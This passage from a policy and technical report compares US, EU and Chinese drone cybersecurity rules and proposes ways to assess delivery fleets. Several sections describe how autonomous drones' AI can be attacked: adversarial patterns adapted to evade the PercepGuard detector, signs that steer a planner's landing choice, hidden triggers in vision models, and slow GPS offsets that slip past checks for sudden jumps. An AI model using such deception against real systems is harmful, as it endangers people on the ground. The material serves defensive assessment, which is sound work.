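The case for including spoofing is the strongest. The FAA's 2024 proposal lists digital GPS data among possible sources of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the FAA's *Workshop 2* (2017) named GPS spoofing as a threat for drone designers to consider. But "digital data" might mean only the navigation message. If so, the proposal would cover a forged message but might not cover a genuine signal that an attacker delays.

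The umbrella in the FlyTrap experiments probably falls outside the definition. The definition excludes jamming as a physical attack, even though jamming disrupts an aircraft's systems, so a harmful effect on the electronics is not enough to meet the definition. A broader reading would treat the camera as an interface like any other. This makes practical sense because an autonomous drone acts on camera images much as it acts on network messages.

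Signs are the hardest case. In the CHAI experiments, the meaning of the words on signs changed where a simulated drone landed, which resembles sending it a command. Under the narrow reading, however, a printed sign is as physical as an umbrella. Oddly, that reading would treat the same words on a hacked electronic billboard as an electronic attack, although the drone sees the same thing.

These readings would lead to different tests. If sensor deception counts, the manufacturer has to include it in the security assessment and show how the drone deals with it. If it does not count, the manufacturer still has to meet ordinary safety requirements, but tests for ordinary faults and bad weather do not show how the drone responds when someone deliberately chooses the worst possible input. The operator's policy may not address sensor deception either, because it deals mainly with unauthorised access,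 and the umbrella's owner never accesses the operator's systems.

The FAA's fact sheet adds to the confusion by describing the duty as protection from "intentional electronic interference", which in ordinary English would include jamming. The agency could resolve this by listing the sensor inputs manufacturers must consider, either in the final rule or in the standard it accepts for compliance.

### European Union rules

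The EU divides drone flights into three categories by risk. The "open" category covers low-risk flights within sight of the pilot, the "specific" category requires an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the "certified" category covers the most dangerous operations. Most deliveries beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) fall into the specific category.

| Law | Who has duties | Main exemptions | Dates |
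|---|---|---|---|
| Part-IS | Traffic services, airlines, approved aircraft designers and producers, and others | Drone operators in the open and specific categories | 16 October 2025 for designers and producers; 22 February 2026 for traffic services and airlines |
| U-space regulation | Drone traffic services, and operators in designated airspace | Model aircraft clubs and the smallest drones | 26 January 2023 |
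| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | Products certified under EU aviation law | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| AI Act | Mainly developers of high-risk AI | Drones, from its direct requirements for high-risk AI | None that binds drone makers directly |

Part-IS is the common name for two EU regulations on information security in aviation, 2022/1645 and 2023/203. They require an organisation to run an information security management system, which means assessing risks, detecting incidents and planning a response. An organisation that can show its regulator that it poses no information security risk to aviation safety may be excused from most of these requirements. Organisations must report serious incidents within 72 hours. This period starts when the organisation learns of the incident, which avoids the problem in the US proposal.

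A company that delivers medicine under a specific-category authorisation is not on the Part-IS list, but its traffic service is. The company has a more general duty under regulation 2019/947, which requires specific-category operators to have measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access. The regulation does not specify the measures, so they depend largely on the operator's risk assessment and the national authority that reviews it.

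The U-space regulation applies only in airspace that a member state has designated as U-space. Operators there must use certified services for network identification, airspace information, flight authorisation and traffic information. The providers of these services need a security management system, and Part-IS adds detailed duties on information security. Neither law requires a provider to test whether the drones using its service can recognise a false airspace closure.

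The Cyber Resilience Act, regulation 2024/2847, will probably change drone design the most. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers that place connected products on the EU market will have to assess the products' cybersecurity risks, ship them with secure default settings, protect them from unauthorised access and keep a list of their software components. They will also have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since September 2026, they have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability.

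These duties affect the PX4 autopilot, whose default settings leave MAVLink unauthenticated. Volunteers who share code without commercial activity are largely outside the Act, but a company that sells a drone running PX4 is responsible for the finished product. From December 2027, that company would struggle to argue that an open command interface is a secure default. Certified drones are exempt because aviation law already covers them. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added cybersecurity requirements to its standards for crewed aircraft, including small aeroplanes and helicopters. In its 2024 proposal, the FAA considered existing rules sufficient for small aeroplanes and helicopters.

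Of the four EU laws, only the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, explicitly describes attacks on AI models. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI to address, where appropriate, data poisoning, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements do not apply directly to drones. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes future aviation rules. EASA published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, but the Article 15 requirements are not yet binding on drone makers.

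Liability law may put some pressure on manufacturers sooner. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove a defect, but a court can presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a drone hits someone after a printed pattern misleads it, the manufacturer might then have to show that its vision model was reasonably safe. This would happen only after an injury, and the directive does not compensate a fleet operator for its own lost drones.

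### Chinese rules

China's interim regulations on drone flights, in force since 1 January 2024, classify civil drones as micro, light, small, medium or large. Medium and large drones need airworthiness approval from the aviation regulator. Micro, light and small drones do not, but they must meet mandatory national product standards. The small class covers take-off weights up to 25 kilograms, so it can include many parcel drones.

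Organisations generally need an operating certificate to fly civil drones, except for micro drones and ordinary agricultural drones. The interim regulations also require the three lighter classes of drone to broadcast identification in flight, and prohibit using drones to send data abroad illegally. The data rule addresses one of the harms in the Ministry of State Security's notice, the transfer of aerial images to a foreign service, but it applies to drone users and does not specify how manufacturers should secure their drones.

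The revised Civil Aviation Law, in force since 1 July 2026, puts the basic system into a national statute. Companies that design, produce, import, maintain or fly civil drones need airworthiness approval unless other rules exempt them, and manufacturers must give each drone a unique product code. The code can help investigators trace a drone and its owner, but it does not prove that the software is genuine or that a broadcast carrying the code came from that drone.

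Product standards set out the detailed technical duties. GB 42590-2023, mandatory since 1 June 2024, covers micro, light and small drones other than model aircraft. Its 17 groups of requirements include geofencing, remote identification, emergency responses, data link protection, electromagnetic compatibility, and obstacle sensing and avoidance. Two more mandatory standards took effect on 1 May 2026, one for registration and activation and the other for identification in flight.

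GB 42590 leaves less to interpretation than the US proposal because it sets specific requirements for the drone and describes how to test them. One laboratory can check whether a drone stops at a geofence, and another can repeat the test. But none of its 17 groups of requirements deals specifically with adversarial patterns, poisoned training data or instructions on signs, so a drone could pass the obstacle test with ordinary objects and still miss one that an attacker had disguised.

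Other Chinese laws cover cybersecurity more generally. Since 2021, companies that provide network products, probably including makers of connected drones, have had to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. Early reporting can speed up repairs, but it also means the Chinese state learns of flaws before users elsewhere have fixed them. American supporters of restrictions on Chinese drones see this as a reason for concern.

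### US restrictions on foreign-made drones

Some US rules depend on where a drone comes from. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 bars federal agencies from buying drones from certain foreign entities, including Chinese ones, and now also restricts the use of federal funds for them. The FAA's proposed Part 108 concentrates on how a drone performs, but it would also generally accept foreign-made drones only from countries that have a suitable airworthiness agreement with the United States.

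The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, went much further on 22 December 2025 by adding all foreign-made drones and critical drone components to its Covered List of equipment it considers an unacceptable national security risk. The components include flight controllers, communication systems, cameras, navigation systems, batteries and motors. New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they need for import or sale. In January 2026 the FCC granted an exemption until 1 January 2027 for drones on a list approved by the Defense Department and for products with enough American content.

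Despite the listing, shops can keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep flying them. Operators may keep older foreign drones longer because they cannot buy the replacements. The restriction could have left known flaws unrepaired, but the FCC has temporarily allowed security updates for drones already in use.

The case for judging drones by origin is that a government may be able to force a manufacturer to help it. CISA's *UAS Cybersecurity* warns that drones from foreign adversaries may contain vulnerabilities that give those countries' officials access to sensitive information. A laboratory test cannot rule this out, because a manufacturer can pass the test honestly and later sign a malicious update under pressure. A hidden trigger in a vision model could also go unnoticed for years. Dependence on foreign suppliers is also a risk. In October 2024, Chinese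 sanctions cut off the battery supply of the American drone maker Skydio, which had to ration batteries to its customers.

The case for judging drones by tested properties is that most known weaknesses are unrelated to where a drone is made. Locke Lord's *Drones Aren't Just Hackers' Targets* (2020), a law firm's summary of work by the research organisation RAND, notes that drone cyber risks do not depend only on the brand. The 105 flaws that Liang and colleagues found were in PX4 and ArduPilot, which American manufacturers also use. A drone built in Texas can have an unsigned command link, and its satellite receiver is as easy to spoof as a foreign drone's. An origin rule may weaken security if it leads buyers to assume that any drone from an approved country is secure.

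DJI, the Chinese company most affected, denies that its drones pose a security threat and says the US government has not published evidence to support the listing. It had repeatedly asked for the security review that Congress ordered in a 2024 law, and has challenged the FCC's decision in court. The company also points to independent audits and settings that let customers fly without an internet connection. These replies somewhat weaken a claim that existing products already send data to the Chinese government, but they do not resolve the concern about a future update, because an audit of today's software cannot rule out a harmful change later.

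The study by Schiller and colleagues shows that outside testing can uncover serious flaws in closed products like DJI's drones, and DJI repaired the flaws the study found. But DJI also falsely stated that its identification signal was encrypted, which shows that a buyer cannot rely on a manufacturer's assurances alone.

Security testing and restrictions on a drone's origin protect against different attackers. For a fleet that photographs military bases or power stations, a state with legal power over the supplier is a realistic threat, and restrictions on origin can reduce it. For a company delivering medicine to gardens, unsigned commands, stolen passwords and cheap jammers are probably more likely problems, and only technical protections help with those. An operator that buys American drones to meet the FCC's rules would still have to check all of these protections.

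### Who must show that the AI resists attack?

In all three legal systems, the manufacturer has the duty that comes closest to covering an attack in which someone feeds false signals to a drone's sensors, but that duty doesn't clearly extend to such an attack in any of them.

| | Closest duty | What remains unclear or uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Under proposed Part 108, the manufacturer protects the drone from unauthorised electronic interactions | Whether false satellite signals, patterns and signs count |
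| European Union | From December 2027, the manufacturer of an uncertified drone assesses its cybersecurity risks | Whether the assessment has to include objects in the scene; certified drones |
| China | The manufacturer meets standards for data-link protection and obstacle avoidance, or seeks airworthiness approval for heavier drones | Deliberate attacks on vision models and planners |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general answer. It covers the risks of the whole product and requires manufacturers to limit the product's attack surface, including external interfaces. A regulator could reasonably count an autonomous drone's camera as one of those interfaces. But manufacturers can normally assess their own drones, because drones are not among the products that need stricter checks under the Act. If a manufacturer decides that patterned umbrellas are not a realistic risk,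 the drone may go on sale without an outside expert reviewing that decision.

The US proposal also relies heavily on the manufacturer's own testing, although the FAA has to accept the standard first. That standard could add AI requirements without a change to the regulation, but there is little guidance to base them on. NIST notes that few resources help ordinary drone users and makers apply existing frameworks to the combined cybersecurity and AI risks of uncrewed systems. China could add an adversarial test to its mandatory standards, and every manufacturer would then have to pass it. But attackers could design new patterns around any fixed, published test, so regulators would have to keep changing it.

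Placing the duty on manufacturers makes sense for most of these attacks, because manufacturers choose the sensors, can examine the vision model and can repair every drone of the same type. An operator usually receives a finished aircraft and cannot retrain its model. But only the operator knows whether a route passes a glass tower or whether strangers can reach a docking station. A workable rule would require the manufacturer to state which attacks it has tested the drone against and under what conditions, and require the operator to stay within those conditions. Until a regulator requires such a statement, an operator can get one only by making it a condition of purchase.

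## How operators and regulators can assess a fleet

It is safer to start an assessment from the data that reaches the drone than from a list of known attacks, which will not include new ones. Unless attackers use physical force, they have to fake, change or block some of that data to affect a flight. A manufacturer's list of the attacks it has tested is useful only if the operator can tell what is missing from it.

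### An assessment in six steps

The same six steps work for any part of a fleet. In this example, the hypothetical medicine drone is checking a customer's garden before it descends.

1. List every input that can change the flight. In the garden, these include the camera picture, the height reading, the delivery coordinates, the map and commands from the control room.
2. Name who could alter each input. A neighbour could put something in front of the camera, and a supplier could tamper with the vision model.
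3. Trace the worst physical result. The model reports clear ground while someone is standing there, and the drone descends onto them.
4. Identify an independent barrier. A downward laser rangefinder could detect the person, provided that it can stop the descent even when the camera reports clear ground.
5. Test the barrier. Engineers force the vision model to report clear ground, put a mannequin under the drone and see whether the rangefinder stops it.
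6. Decide what to fix. If the narrow laser beam passes beside the mannequin, the operator could add a wider sensor, have a supervisor approve each descent or stop garden deliveries.

Some inputs are easy to miss because they do not look like flight data. For example, a blank field in the ordering system belongs on the list if the software turns it into zero latitude and longitude, which can make a drone running ArduPilot put down its payload in the wrong place. Engineers can look for such inputs by changing one value at a time in a simulator and checking whether the route, speed or landing changes.

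By forcing the model to give a wrong answer, testers avoid having to design an adversarial pattern. The result is also more general, because a barrier that works whenever the model is wrong will work against patterns nobody has designed yet. The test does not show how easy the model is to fool. An attacker may also try to fool the rangefinder, so the rangefinder needs its own assessment.

The UK CAA's *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* lists four options for the final decision on a risk: treat it, tolerate it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity. The regulator recommends recording the reason for the choice and naming a person responsible. Transferring the risk is a poor choice when people could get hurt, because insurance does not prevent crashes.

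According to *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of 144 studies, security defences that need a lot of computing shorten a drone's flight time, and attackers can exploit this by draining the battery. After adding such a defence, the operator should check that the drone can still get home with a safe battery reserve.

### What the published methods cover

European operators in the specific category commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, sets out the method in *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024). The operator rates the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together, these ratings give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must lose control less often and provide stronger evidence, as EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R*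 (2025) explains.

Neither rating reflects how much someone might want to attack the fleet. A drone carrying valuable medicine gets the same level as one carrying sandwiches if they fly the same route in the same way. The ratings also leave out how many drones share the same software, which determines how far one successful attack can spread.

JARUS's version of SORA includes detailed cybersecurity requirements, but the EU removed them from its own. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) calls them "insufficiently proportionate", meaning too heavy for the risks. The agency still recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III. The UK guidance keeps much more of the detail.

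| Topic | SAIL I–II | SAIL III–IV | SAIL V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Basic review of threats | Assessment by a recognised method | Same, validated by a third party |
| Satellite positioning | Basic protections | Jamming detection, several satellite systems and signal monitoring | Same, validated by a third party |
| Tests of the defences | None | Evaluation against an industry standard | Evaluation against an aviation standard, validated by a third party |

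For command links, the guidance requires basic authentication at SAIL II and above, but encryption and replay protection only at SAIL IV and above. A SAIL III drone could therefore meet the guidance without anyone testing whether it accepts a recorded command that is replayed to it. The guidance is not yet final. The UK CAA (2026) lists a third version from February 2026 and asks for industry feedback before it becomes part of the official compliance material, but the document now carries a notice of temporary withdrawal.

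The 2025 text covers AI in little depth. It mentions manipulated, incomplete and biased training data, but its passage on autonomous control does not cover patterns or signs in front of a camera. The UK CAA considers it "premature" to suggest much beyond a thorough assessment, control over the origin of training data, and algorithms that users cannot change. Fixed algorithms prevent tampering, but they also give an attacker a target that stays the same.

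The guidance also advises operators to ignore implausible scenarios and highly complex chains of events. This keeps the work manageable but could exclude a realistic attack. For example, a banner could cause a drone to detour, and the detour could trigger a landing near a thief. This may look like a complex chain even though each step is plausible.

*Airworthiness cybersecurity of remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS)* (2026), from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, comes closest to the six steps. An assessor lists the aircraft's functions, identifies threats to each one, plans protections and verifies that they work. The regulator asks for detailed work where losing a function would be hazardous or catastrophic. It also recommends checking whether a single protection is meant to stop several threats, since its failure could expose the drone to all of them.

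CASA's table of aircraft parts and threats has no row for camera perception or learned planning. For satellite receivers, CASA asks that the position estimate withstand "rapid or unexpected changes". A spoofer can avoid rapid changes by adding only 20 centimetres of error each second, so an assessor who tests only for sudden jumps could approve a drone that is easy to lead off course.

CASA refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for company-wide security. Version 2.0 groups the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This suits the fleet platform, where the main concerns are accounts, networks and backups. But the framework describes general outcomes rather than tests for particular machines, so an operator could follow it without ever testing how a drone responds to a printed pattern. NIST covers AI risks in a separate framework.

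ASSURE's *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management* (2025), an FAA-funded research project, concludes that general frameworks like NIST's are necessary but not sufficient for drones. The researchers argue that the most important part of a drone's attack surface is where its computers meet the physical world. Their own framework is a catalogue in which an engineer can look up an attack and find possible remedies and tools for applying them. For a flaw in autopilot code, for example, it lists remedies such as fuzz testing and tools such as PGFuzz.

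The catalogue is practical and covers network, software and hardware attacks, but it has no separate entry for attacks on learned models, so an engineer worried about a deceptive sign would not know where to look. The team recommends expanding the framework over time.

Drones' *Guide for cybersecurity in UAS operations* describes security profiles that the industry association UAV DACH developed for commercial operators. EASA covers machine learning separately, in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Because AI and cybersecurity are in separate documents, each team of assessors may assume the other has tested for deliberate deception. The operator should name one person to confirm that this testing was done.

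### The six layers of a 200-drone fleet

For the medicine fleet, the assessment could begin with one question for each layer.

| Layer | Question | Evidence to demand | Test | Result that should stop flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Can an outsider command a drone? | Security settings for every link, and a separate key for each drone | Send forged, altered and replayed commands on a test bench | The drone obeys any of them |
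| Position sensing | Can a slow false offset go unnoticed? | Independent position sources, and the largest error they can miss | Add offsets at several speeds in a simulator | The drone crosses a safety boundary before it reacts |
| Flight software | Can someone install unsafe software or get past a safeguard? | Component list, update record and the files that signatures cover | Try altered and outdated firmware; add a no-fly zone during a simulated flight | The drone accepts the firmware or enters the zone |
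| Camera perception | Can a visual trick cause a collision? | Attack tests on the current model, and details of the backup sensor | Force wrong detections, then let experts attack the model and the backup together | The drone would hit a mannequin or obstacle |
| Decision-making | Can a sign or bad plan get past fixed limits? | Permitted actions, and the software that enforces them | Show false "safe to land" signs and submit forbidden plans | The drone carries out a dangerous plan |
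| Shared platforms | Can one account disrupt the whole fleet? | Account permissions, update stages and recovery plans | Hire testers to break in using a low-level account | The testers can command drones or change the whole fleet's routes |

After a failed test, the operator should stop every flight that depends on the missing protection, but not necessarily the whole fleet. If the drone descends onto the mannequin, the operator could suspend garden deliveries and keep flying between fenced depots. If a low-level account can command any aircraft, all 200 should stay on the ground until engineers remove that access.

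Paying professionals to test the platform is worthwhile because the staff who built it may overlook its weaknesses. China's Ministry of State Security recommends regular assessments and penetration tests, in which authorized specialists try to break in. A test environment should have the same software and permissions as the real platform but no connection to drones in flight.

After testing the layers separately, the operator needs at least one exercise that combines them, because the drone might still fly to an attacker even if each layer passes its own test. For example, testers could show the drone a false obstacle, cut its link and record where it lands.

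Legal limits may make some tests difficult. ASSURE had to change its test plan because of legal rulings during the approval process. Jamming or spoofing outdoors is generally illegal without permission because it can affect other users, so engineers often have to test in a shielded room, through a cable or in a simulator. These methods are good for checking how software responds to a bad signal but may miss effects such as reflections from buildings.

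### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the operator tests the rangefinder 300 times and it stops the descent every time. The result is encouraging, but the true failure rate may not be zero. If the barrier failed 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 percent

A failure rate above 1 percent would make 300 clean trials even less likely. Statisticians therefore say that the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. With no failures in n independent trials, a convenient approximation is:

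upper bound ≈ 3 / n

A bound of 1 percent is not very reassuring for a busy fleet. If the 200 drones each make ten deliveries a day, and 50 of those daily deliveries run into a dangerous situation, a barrier that fails 1 percent of the time would fail about once every two days. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, so engineers would probably need to combine flight tests with simulations and a second barrier.

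The trials also have to be independent. A camera can take 300 pictures in ten seconds, but they show almost the same scene and do not count as 300 trials. Similarly, suppose the team makes 30 descents in each of ten gardens, and whether the barrier works depends entirely on the garden. The test then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, or 26 percent

The results of even 300 independent trials apply only to conditions like those tested. Success with mannequins on dry grass is weak evidence about a child beside a reflective pond. The report should therefore state the weather, light, height, surfaces, software version and kind of attack alongside the number of trials. If a trial fails and engineers repair the fault, they should restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a different system.

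Before relying on the reported accuracy of a detector that learns from data, an operator should ask for results from another city or aircraft type. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* cites a review by Islam and colleagues of AI systems that detect intrusions. The systems' accuracy often exceeded 99 percent, but it often fell substantially on data from a different source.

Even an accurate detector can produce too many false alarms. If a fleet makes 2,000 flights a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal flights raises 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. With one real attack a year, almost all the alarms will be false, and supervisors may start to ignore them.

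Products are also hard to compare. Sharifi and colleagues note that anti-jamming research has no standard benchmarks and that studies use different jammers, radio conditions and measures of success. A buyer choosing between two radios should test both against the same jammer in the same setting instead of comparing the percentages in their brochures.

### Testing against someone who adapts

Random trials estimate how often a defence fails under a chosen range of conditions, but an attacker looks for the conditions in which it fails. Suppose one banner design in 1,000 gets past the defence. A tester who tries 300 random designs has a 74 percent chance of finding no failures. An attacker with a copy of the software can try 10,000 designs in a simulator, almost certainly find one that works, and then use it every time.

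Testers need to know how a defence works and adapt their attacks to it. In the FlyTrap experiments, for example, patterns adapted to avoid the PercepGuard check rarely triggered it, so testing only the original patterns would have made PercepGuard look far more effective than it was.

When an adaptive test finds no attack, the useful result is a description of the testers' effort, such as "three specialists with a copy of the model found no working attack in four weeks", rather than just "no successful attacks". The test does not give a failure rate, because the testers did not choose their attacks at random. A better-funded attacker might still succeed with more time, but the operator can judge whether such an attacker is likely to target a medicine delivery.

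Testers need both random trials, which show how the system handles ordinary variation, and adaptive tests, which show how quickly a determined person can break it. They should save every successful attack and repeat it after each repair, then look for a new attack that gets around the repair.

### Ranking threats when there are few incidents

Laboratory success rates are a poor way to decide what to fix first, because they do not show how often anyone will try. A simple estimate has three parts:

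expected harm a year = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose someone uses a deceptive sign once a year, with a 90 percent chance of disrupting one drone. Someone also tries to steal an administrator's account once a year, with a 5 percent chance of success, which would let them disrupt all 200 drones.

deceptive sign: 1 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 drones a year

stolen account: 1 × 0.05 × 200 = 10 drones a year

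The stolen account deserves attention first, although the sign is 18 times more likely to work on each attempt. The ranking changes if there are more than about 11 sign attempts a year. The operator therefore does not need an exact count, only a judgment of whether the number is likely to be above or below 11.

A lack of known incidents may not show that attacks are rare. If operators recognise only one sign attack in ten, because the rest look like failed deliveries, a year with no recognised attacks is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with an average of up to 30 actual attacks a year, well above the threshold. Investigating failed deliveries better would narrow this range more than another laboratory demonstration would.

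Public incidents, including an intrusion into an inspection platform, the takeover of a manufacturer's internet domain and widespread interference with satellite signals, still provide some guidance on how to rank attacks. There appears to be no public case of an attacker crashing a commercial delivery drone with an adversarial pattern or a deceptive sign. This is a reason to rank those attacks lower but not to leave them out, because autonomous fleets are new and attackers can copy a method once it becomes public.

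Counting disrupted drones also gives every disruption equal weight, but a drone landing on one person is worse than 200 drones being grounded for an hour. An operator should set a minimum standard for outcomes that could kill, such as requiring two independent barriers, and use the estimates of expected harm to rank the rest. The UK CAA's template, which multiplies probability by impact, needs the same minimum standard because a low guess for probability can give a very serious outcome a low score.

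### AI defences or access control first?

There is a strong case for spending on access control before AI-specific defences. Multi-factor login, separate keys and limited permissions are well understood and fairly cheap, and they also protect the vision models from tampering. An intruder who can already send commands to every drone does not need printed patterns to fool the drones' cameras. Current official guidance largely reflects this priority, with detailed requirements for passwords and networks but little on deceptive images.

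The opposing argument is that access control does not stop a stranger from using an umbrella to mislead a drone's AI. Some AI defences also take longer to add. An operator can turn on multi-factor login in a day, but a second distance sensor may require a new aircraft design. If manufacturers wait for a serious attack before adding these defences, they may have thousands of drones in service that they cannot easily fix.

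An operator with an existing fleet should secure its accounts, links and updates first, unless the assessment finds that tricking a drone's camera could injure someone. A manufacturer designing its next drone should include independent sensors and fixed limits on the planner. These safeguards also protect against ordinary mistakes, such as failing to detect a crane, so they can be worth their cost even if nobody ever attacks the camera.

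The UK CAA's view that most AI protections are premature is too cautious. Research on making models resist every adversarial pattern is immature, but a rangefinder that stops a descent does not depend on that research, and engineers can test it today.

### What operators, manufacturers and regulators should each do

Operators can check what they configure and control. For the medicine fleet, this includes signing keys, user accounts, docking stations, landing sites and failsafe settings. The operator can also run exercises to measure how long supervisors take to notice a false position or a suspicious route change. It should repeat the assessment when it starts flying in a new area.

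Only the manufacturer can show how the closed parts of the drone work, so the operator should ask it which sensors feed each barrier, what data trained the vision model, which files the firmware signature covers and what happened in adaptive tests. If the manufacturer does not want to give customers the model, an independent laboratory could test it under a confidentiality agreement. If the manufacturer refuses to provide either the evidence or laboratory access, the operator has a reason not to fly the drone over people.

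Regulators have to decide how much of this evidence to check themselves. Under the EU's version of SORA, most evidence about a drone's design consists of declarations for operations up to SAIL III. SAIL IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and SAIL V and VI require a type certificate. EASA also allows national authorities to use outside bodies to evaluate evidence, which could help authorities that lack AI specialists. When such a body gives advice, the authority still makes the final decision.

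A self-declaration may be reasonable for a single drone over empty fields, but it is weak evidence that a vision model can resist an attacker. Regulators could check a random sample of declarations and repeat some of the tests, which would give manufacturers a reason to keep honest records even if nobody reviews every application.

Regulators are also the only ones who can compare incidents across many fleets. To find patterns, they would need incident reports like those in the proposed US rule, along with the drone type, software and model versions, location, weather, sensor readings and total hours flown. Without the hours, a large fleet with ten incidents could look less safe than a small fleet with two, even if the large fleet had fewer incidents per hour.

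Near misses belong in the same database, because a company may mistake a jammer for a faulty receiver. Publishing the results without company names would let other operators check for the same problem and might make companies more willing to report.

Investigators need good records to tell an attack from a malfunction. Because spoofing can leave the final position estimate looking normal, the drone should also save the separate satellite, inertial and camera readings for at least a minute before and after an alarm. The UK guidance calls for tamper-proof logs at SAIL IV and above, but smaller fleets would benefit from them too.

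An update to a vision or planning model can make earlier test results unreliable even if the drone looks the same. CASA recommends repeating security checks when new threats appear or when the aircraft's functions, equipment or operations change significantly. Regulators should state that retraining a model can count as such a change. Otherwise, a manufacturer might test version 12 thoroughly and then send version 13 to every drone, relying on the old result.

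A full set of flight tests after every small update would be too slow and could delay urgent repairs. A practical rule would require manufacturers to automatically repeat all saved attacks and a set of normal flights before each release. The benchmark by Ferrag and colleagues makes this fairly easy for language-model planners, because it can run the same attacks on a new model. A new sensor, a new source of training data or a large change in the model's behaviour would require new adaptive tests and flights. Regulators should collect the results for each version so they can see, after an incident, which drones have the same model and which tests it passed.
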